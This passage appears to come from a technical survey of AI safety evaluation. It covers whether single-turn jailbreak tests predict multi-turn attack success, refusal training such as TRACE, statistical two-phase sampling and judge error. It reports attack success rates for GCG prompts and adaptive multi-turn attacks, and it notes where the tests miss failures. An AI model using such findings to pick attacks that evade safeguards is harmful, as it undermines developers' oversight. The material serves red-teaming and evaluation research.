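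In a separate *SaFeR-Steer* experiment, fine-tuning the smaller model on single-turn data raised its multi-turn pass rate from 12.6% to 21.8%, while fine-tuning it on multi-turn data raised the rate to 41.6%. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the rate to 17.1% with single-turn data and raised it to 55.5% with multi-turn data. The multi-turn training and test dialogues came from similar generation pipelines, which probably helped the model trained on multi-turn data.

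Single-turn data can do better with a different training objective. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, used 400 harmful requests, each paired with a safe response and a rejected one. (TRACE is a training method, not to be confused with the TRACES warning system.) It gives more weight to the words of the safe response that lead towards a refusal. To find them, it compares the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that the original model gives each word with the probability $\pi_{\text{abl}}$ from a copy with its refusal mechanism removed. For word $y_j$ in context $c_j$,

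$$r_j=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid c_j)-\log\pi_{\text{abl}}(y_j\mid c_j),\qquad G_j=r_j+\lambda G_{j+1}.$$

The second equation passes credit backwards, so the "I" in "I cannot help" gets some credit for the "cannot" that follows. The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly that credit fades. A second part of the method makes selected words of the rejected response, and probable substitutes for them, less likely. A third part limits damage to the model's other abilities.

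The researchers tested five models with seven multi-turn attack methods, five of which adapt to the model's replies. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 29.0% with TRACE and 51.9% with the best alternative for each model. All the alternatives used the same 400 pairs as TRACE, so the improvement can't come from the data alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning left multi-turn ASR at about 60%, while TRACE lowered it to 27.1%. Removing TRACE's weighting of safe responses raised it to 50.4%.

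That is good evidence that some single-turn training transfers, but the single-turn score overstated the benefit. The forecast in the last column assumes $k$, the equivalent number of independent single-turn attempts, stayed the same after training. The single-turn ASR comes from the GCG set of attack prompts.

| Model | Single-turn ASR, before and after | Multi-turn ASR, before and after | Forecast multi-turn ASR |
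|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 18.0%, 0.1% | 62.3%, 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.6%, 3.3% | 59.9%, 27.1% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 7.0%, 0% | 56.4%, 27.3% | 0% |

After Qwen3.5 9B was trained, both sets of single-turn attacks the researchers used had a 0% success rate against it, but one multi-turn method still succeeded 76.7% of the time.

The choice of single-turn test also mattered. On Llama 3.1 8B, each of the seven alternatives to TRACE lowered ASR on one of the two single-turn sets and raised it on the other. Five of them had a slightly higher average multi-turn ASR than the original model. One of these five, X-Boundary, had cut GCG success by almost a third, but that improvement didn't carry over to multi-turn attacks.

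Some of the published figures need checking. The seven multi-turn results for the original Qwen3.5 27B match those for Llama 3.1 8B to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Several results for the alternatives also recur across models. TRACE's benefit on Llama may be slightly overstated because the researchers explored its settings on that model.

Part of the benefit may come from refusing more requests of every kind. On Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE raised the refusal rate on safe prompts from 5.5% to 17.2%. A milder setting of TRACE refused 12.2% of safe prompts, close to the 11.8% for an alternative called W-DOOR. Its multi-turn ASR was still much lower, at 31.3% compared with 59.3% for W-DOOR, so general caution can't explain most of that difference.

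### Why the transfer isn't automatic

Li and colleagues also worked out when suppressing harmful responses to single prompts would limit harm in conversations. They first proved that a single-turn training loss can't do so by itself, since two models with identical losses can behave completely differently on histories that the training never included. With further assumptions, they derived an upper bound on the expected number of unsafe responses in $T$ turns:

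$$R_T\le\left[1-\rho\left(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta}\right)\right]B+L.$$

The risk budget $B$ is how likely the original model would be to produce unsafe words in the situations that arise with the new model. $\rho$ is the share of that budget in situations the training covers, and $\Delta$ is how strongly the training suppressed unsafe words on its own examples. $\varepsilon$ allows for differences between a training example and the matching point in a conversation. $L$ is any risk the training adds elsewhere.

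Suppose training makes unsafe words ten times less likely on the training examples and covers 80% of the budget. If the probability of unsafe words can differ by a factor of 1.4 between an example and its counterpart in conversation, the bound is 36% of $B$, plus $L$. If it can differ by a factor of about 3.2, the bound is the whole of $B$, so the tenfold improvement on the training examples doesn't guarantee any improvement in conversation.

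A single-turn test on similar prompts mainly reflects $\Delta$. Coverage, the mismatch and the added risk all depend on conversations, so two training methods with equal single-turn gains can have very different effects on multi-turn safety. Even a favourable bound doesn't prove that the new model is safer than the old one, because the old model would have produced different conversations.

### Predicting models better than the old ones

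A new model may also fall outside the range of models used to fit a predictor. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) includes a test of this problem for ordinary benchmarks. It compares methods that estimate a model's full score from a tenth of the questions. Most of these methods use earlier models' results to determine which questions are informative and how to convert the partial result into a full score.

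The researchers fitted these methods on weaker models, from the bottom 50% or 70%, and tested them only on the top 30%. In this test, choosing questions at random beat every other method except AIPW on two measures of error and two of ranking. AIPW did about as well as random choice. When the test models resembled the ones used for fitting, random choice and AIPW both did significantly worse than the learned methods.

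Choosing questions at random still works because it assumes nothing about earlier models. The average score on randomly chosen questions is an unbiased estimate of any model's full score. A learned method does better only while the relationships it learned still apply. They may no longer apply if, for example, every strong model correctly answers a question that separated weak ones.

Predicting multi-turn failure from single prompts is even harder, because single-turn tests aren't a sample of multi-turn tests. Using more single prompts would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't correct the conversion from single-turn to multi-turn failure rates. The conversion fitted to Cisco's results for open-weight models predicted failure rates that were too high for its closed models, and the forecasts for TRACE were far too low.

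### A shared cause

A correlation across existing models can also be high for reasons unrelated to training. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied one such reason, general capability. They combined the results of 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, then measured the rank correlation between that score and a range of safety benchmarks.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
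|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval (discrimination in decisions) | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI (harmful conduct in text games) | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 |

A higher safety score is better on every benchmark, so the negative figures mean that more capable models tended to behave worse.

If capability $C$ is the only thing that two tests $S$ and $M$ have in common, and the relationships are linear, then

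$$\text{corr}(S,M)=\text{corr}(S,C)\times\text{corr}(M,C).$$

If we use the rank correlations as an approximation, ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores would have a correlation of about 0.67 even if the tests had nothing in common besides their relationship with capability. A buyer could use a new model's score on one to roughly guess its score on the other, as long as both kept the same relationship with capability. But a developer who trained a model specifically on ETHICS questions would have no reason to expect a better TruthfulQA score.

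Davies found that capability explained little of the variation in resistance to attack, so it may not be the main shared cause of single-turn and multi-turn results. Another possible cause is the amount of safety work a company does. A company that trains its models carefully against single prompts may also train them against long attacks, and its models will then do well on both tests even if training for one has no effect on the other.

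An invented example shows how misleading this can be. One company's three models fail 2%, 3% and 4% of single prompts and 14%, 12% and 10% of conversations. Another company's three models fail 20%, 22% and 24% of single prompts and 60%, 58% and 56% of conversations. The rank correlation across all six is 0.54, slightly higher than in Cisco's closed set. Yet within each company, the models that did better on single prompts did worse in conversation. The single-turn test would help a buyer choose between the companies, but it would lead an engineer choosing between versions of one company's model to pick the wrong one every time.

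Conversely, a measure can track changes in one model but still be a poor way to compare that model with its competitors. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from what turns out to be true. It can be a fair way to compare methods of improving those probabilities in one model. Across different language models, however, it had a correlation of 0.96 with plain accuracy, so it mostly reflected how often each model was correct.

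## Using cheap tests together with a smaller number of full conversations

A developer can benefit from a single-turn test before knowing whether it predicts multi-turn failure. Survey statisticians use a similar approach called two-phase sampling, or double sampling, in which a cheap measurement makes an estimate based on an expensive one more precise. *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) credits Neyman with introducing the design in 1938. In safety testing, the developer would run the single-turn test on many cases, each a harmful goal or situation that can be tested in either format, and run full conversations on a random subset of them.

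### Correcting the estimate

The textbook chapter *Two-phase random sampling* combines the two sets of results with a regression. In the notation of safety testing, the estimated multi-turn failure rate is

$$\hat M=\bar m_{\text{sub}}+b\,(\bar s_{\text{all}}-\bar s_{\text{sub}}).$$

Here $\bar m_{\text{sub}}$ is the multi-turn failure rate in the subset, and $\bar s_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{sub}}$ are the single-turn failure rates across all cases and in the subset. The slope $b$ comes from the subset. With pass/fail results, it is the multi-turn failure rate among cases that failed the single-turn test minus the rate among cases that passed it.

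Suppose a model fails 5% of 2,000 single-turn tests. The developer picks 200 of these cases at random for full conversations, and 14 of them (7%) are single-turn failures. The model fails 12 of those 14 conversations and 48 of the other 186, or 30% overall. The slope is the difference between the two groups' failure rates, about 0.60. Because the subset has a higher share of single-turn failures than the full set, the formula lowers the estimate to $30\%+0.60\times(5\%-7\%)$, or 28.8%.

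The single-turn rate of 5% was far below the multi-turn rate, but this did not matter because the formula uses only the difference between two single-turn rates. If the single-turn test were unrelated to the multi-turn result, $b$ would be close to zero and the estimate would be close to the subset's own rate. The method still requires a random subset and conversations with the model being assessed.

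*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to predictions from any machine-learning system, with confidence intervals that are valid without assumptions about how the system works. For a simple average, the original method amounts to setting $b=1$, which can make the estimate less precise than ignoring the predictions. In Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations, where the first-turn result differed from the final one 45% of the time, a tester using $b=1$ would have needed at least a fifth more conversations for the same precision than one who ignored the first-turn results. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this problem by adjusting $b$ to the quality of the predictions.

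*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions then make the estimate less efficient but still valid, unless the developer trained the predictor on the same cases used for the correction. The predictor's errors on those cases would look too small, and the intervals would be too narrow. A developer who used a trained predictor such as TRACES would need separate cases for training and correction.

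### When the cheap test pays for itself

The saving depends on cost and on the correlation $r$ between the two results across cases. With $n$ full conversations and $n'$ single-turn tests, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$V=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-r^2}{n}+\frac{r^2}{n'}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the conversation results. Let a conversation cost $c$ and a single-turn test $c'$. Murakami (1950), in *Some considerations on the ratio and regression estimates*, derived the cheapest mix. For a given precision, its cost is proportional to

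$$\left(\sqrt{c(1-r^2)}+\sqrt{c'r^2}\right)^2,$$

compared with $c$ for conversations alone. The table shows the cost as a percentage of the cost of conversations alone. The 10:1 ratio is the practitioner's memo's figure for a ten-turn test.

| Correlation $r$ | Cost if conversations cost 10 times as much | Cost if they cost 100 times as much | Cost if single-turn tests are free |
|---|---|---|---|
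| 0.5 | 105% | 84% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 88% | 61% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 52% | 28% | 19% |

If a full conversation costs ten times as much as a single-turn test, adding single-turn tests saves money only when the correlation $r$ between the two results is above about 0.57. However cheap the tests are, they can't save more than a fraction $r^2$ of the cost of reaching the same precision with conversations alone. With $r=0.9$, 157 conversations and 1,025 single-turn tests give the same precision as 500 conversations.

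Grassland researchers have worked with the same ratio. In *Optimum Allocation in Multivariate Double Sampling for Biomass Estimation*, Ahmed and Bonham (1982) found that clipping the plants on a plot took ten times as long as estimating their weight by eye. Their figures for one grass imply a correlation of about 0.98 between the estimated and clipped weights. With a correlation that high, combining the two methods would save about 72% of the measuring time.

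Cheap judges of language models have done less well. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, used automated ratings to reduce the number of human comparisons between two models' responses by up to 12.2% with an off-the-shelf rater and 24.8% with a fine-tuned one. Those savings correspond to correlations with human judgments of about 0.35 and 0.50, so both raters would have raised the total cost if a rating had cost a tenth as much as a human comparison. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, reached a target precision with about 40% of the usual budget in one experiment, but both raters were language models, and the team had fine-tuned the cheap one to predict the expensive one's verdicts.

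In both studies, the cheap and expensive raters judged the same responses. A single-turn test and a conversation produce different responses, so a high correlation between their results is harder to get.

Pass/fail scoring also limits the correlation. If a model fails a share $p$ of single-turn tests and a larger share $q$ of conversations, the highest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}}.$$

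The model reaches this maximum when every case that fails the single-turn test also fails in conversation. At the rates Cisco measured for GPT-5.4 (2.74% and 24.68%), $r_{\max}$ is about 0.29, so even a free single-turn test could save at most 9%. Most multi-turn failures would be among the cases that passed the single-turn test, and the test result can't identify which ones.

Single-turn failure rates are much higher on the MT-AgentRisk benchmark, and the limit on the correlation is between 0.56 and 0.75 for the four models with published pairs. But the multi-turn version averages only 3.19 requests, so a single-turn test needs a correlation of about 0.85 to break even, which is above the limit for all four models.

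The pass/fail limit can be avoided by using a graded score, such as the model's probability of giving a harmful response or the judge's estimate of how close a response came to being harmful. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) divides a budget among several proxies, which could include plain prompts and recorded prefixes.

### Testing only the cases that look risky

A more obvious way to save money is screening, in which the developer runs full conversations only for cases that failed the single-turn test. Screening can miss the many failures that begin with a harmless first turn. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases.

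| Single-turn result | Cases | Would fail in conversation | Found by screening | Found by screening plus 10% of unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 950 | 190 | 0 | about 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 230 | 40 | about 59 |

Screening misses 190 of the 230 failures, or 83%, even though 80% of the cases it flags are real failures. The developer can't detect these misses from the screening results alone. Running full conversations for a random one in ten of the unflagged cases, 95 in total, would find about 19 failures, which implies about 190 among all unflagged cases. The developer can then estimate both the overall failure rate (23%) and the share of failures that screening misses.

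If a conversation costs ten times as much as a single-turn test, this design costs 2,450 units. The same money would pay for 245 randomly chosen conversations and no single-turn tests. Those conversations would find about 56 failures, nearly as many as this design, and the margin of error on the overall rate would be about five percentage points instead of seven. If the developer has already run the single-turn tests for another purpose, the remaining 1,450 units would pay for only 145 random conversations, which would find about 33 failures. In that case, screening plus a random share is clearly better for finding failures to fix.

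Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues show that, generally, cases should be more likely to get an expensive check when the cheap test's expected error is larger, and the least predictable cases may be checked with certainty. Every case must have some chance of being checked, because the correction weights each checked case by the inverse of its chance of selection. *Two-phase random sampling* describes a European soil survey that didn't meet this requirement. It drew roughly 22,000 sites from a larger survey, but each site in that survey had either no chance or an unknown chance of selection. Researchers therefore can't use the standard methods to estimate average soil properties and must rely on a statistical model instead.

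Checking only uncertain cases can miss failures that the cheap test marks safe with high confidence. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) studies a safety judge that sends uncertain cases to a second judge. In a sample of 200 responses, human annotators found ten harmful ones that the first judge had confidently marked safe. When the researchers gave the same ten responses to the second judge, GPT-4o mini, it missed all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one. Spending more on a second automated judge would therefore have caught few of these failures.

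A random check also can't rule out rare failures. If all 95 unflagged cases had passed, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 29 failures among the 950. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much evidence a test of a given size can provide and applied the result to eight sets of safety tests. The sets were large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Two-phase sampling can reduce the number of conversations by a useful fraction, but it can't make up for a shortfall that large.

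### Cisco's 15-point rule

In its report on closed models, Cisco recommends manually reviewing any model before deployment if its single-turn and multi-turn ASRs differ by more than 15 percentage points. Cisco doesn't explain why it chose 15 points. It also recommends holding back a release if ASR on the most effective single-turn procedures or content types rises by more than three points, and it does explain that threshold: a rise of that size is more than the largest margin of error in the single-turn results.

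The 15-point rule is a poor test of danger. It flags Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn ASR of all, but not Claude Opus 4.5, whose multi-turn ASR was five times its single-turn ASR. A model that failed 60% of both tests would pass without review. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that comparisons of ASRs often lack a sound basis, and subtracting one ASR from another has the same weakness when the two tests use different prompts.

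The rule makes more sense as a test of whether a model's single-turn rate is a good proxy for its multi-turn rate, because a large gap in either direction means that it is a bad estimate. Some results are still uncertain. The gap is about 19 points for both GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on, and about 13 for Claude Opus 4.6. The margins of error are three to five points, so repeating the tests could move any of these three across the rule's threshold.

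The rule also can't reduce the amount of testing, because a developer has to run the multi-turn test to calculate the gap. Two separate rules would be better. The developer would use an upper limit on the corrected multi-turn rate to decide whether the model needs a safety review, and would test a larger sample of conversations if the relationship between the two tests changed.

### Records for the next test

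A developer needs both the single-turn and full-conversation results for every case in the subset, along with the case's chance of selection. Overall failure rates aren't enough to calculate $r$ or $b$, which is why Cisco's figures give only an upper limit on the correlation. Once the developer has $r$ and $b$, the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) show how many full conversations a future test needs, given the number of single-turn results.

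Repeating both tests on some cases helps explain a low correlation between them, because random variation lowers the observed correlation even if the underlying risks match perfectly. If two runs of the single-turn test correlate at 0.8 across cases and two runs of the conversation at 0.5, the correlation between the tests can't exceed $\sqrt{0.8\times0.5}$, or about 0.63. Conversations are probably noisier. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), an audit of product recommendations rather than safety, measured how much the websites retrieved in repeated runs overlapped. The average overlap was 0.26 for multi-turn runs and 0.50 to 0.61 for single-turn runs. For estimating the average failure rate, though, running a conversation on a new case usually helps more than repeating an old one.

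Judge error should be recorded separately, because the correction treats the judge's verdict on each conversation as true. If the same judge wrongly flags a subject in both tests, its mistakes will raise $r$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from responses that people have also labelled, then correcting the result for them. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) used this kind of correction to test whether a failure rate is below a set limit, and tried the method on data that included the safety dataset SafeRLHF.

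With the error rates Timm and colleagues found for their judge, a true failure rate of 5% would produce a measured rate of about 6%. Suppose people have labelled 100 harmful and 500 safe responses, and the judge has labelled another 10,000. Under Feng, Shen and colleagues' formula, the measured rate would have to be below about 4.8% to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is under 5%. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's false-alarm rate, so having people label more safe responses would help much more than running the judge on more responses.

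Reusing one set of human labels for several models would save money, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that developers must justify this, because a judge may make different errors on different models. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) shows how large the savings can be. It ranked systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the full cost, using expensive labels for only 5% of cases. Its own formula suggested that labeling about 17% of cases would have been best for precision.

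Developers should report the date of the last paired check along with the model version, prompts and attacker used, since training can change how the two tests relate. Reusing an outdated slope $b$ makes the new estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the formula is unbiased for any slope fixed in advance. But if a developer reuses the failure rate from the old conversations in place of $\bar m_{\text{sub}}$, the estimate will describe the old model.
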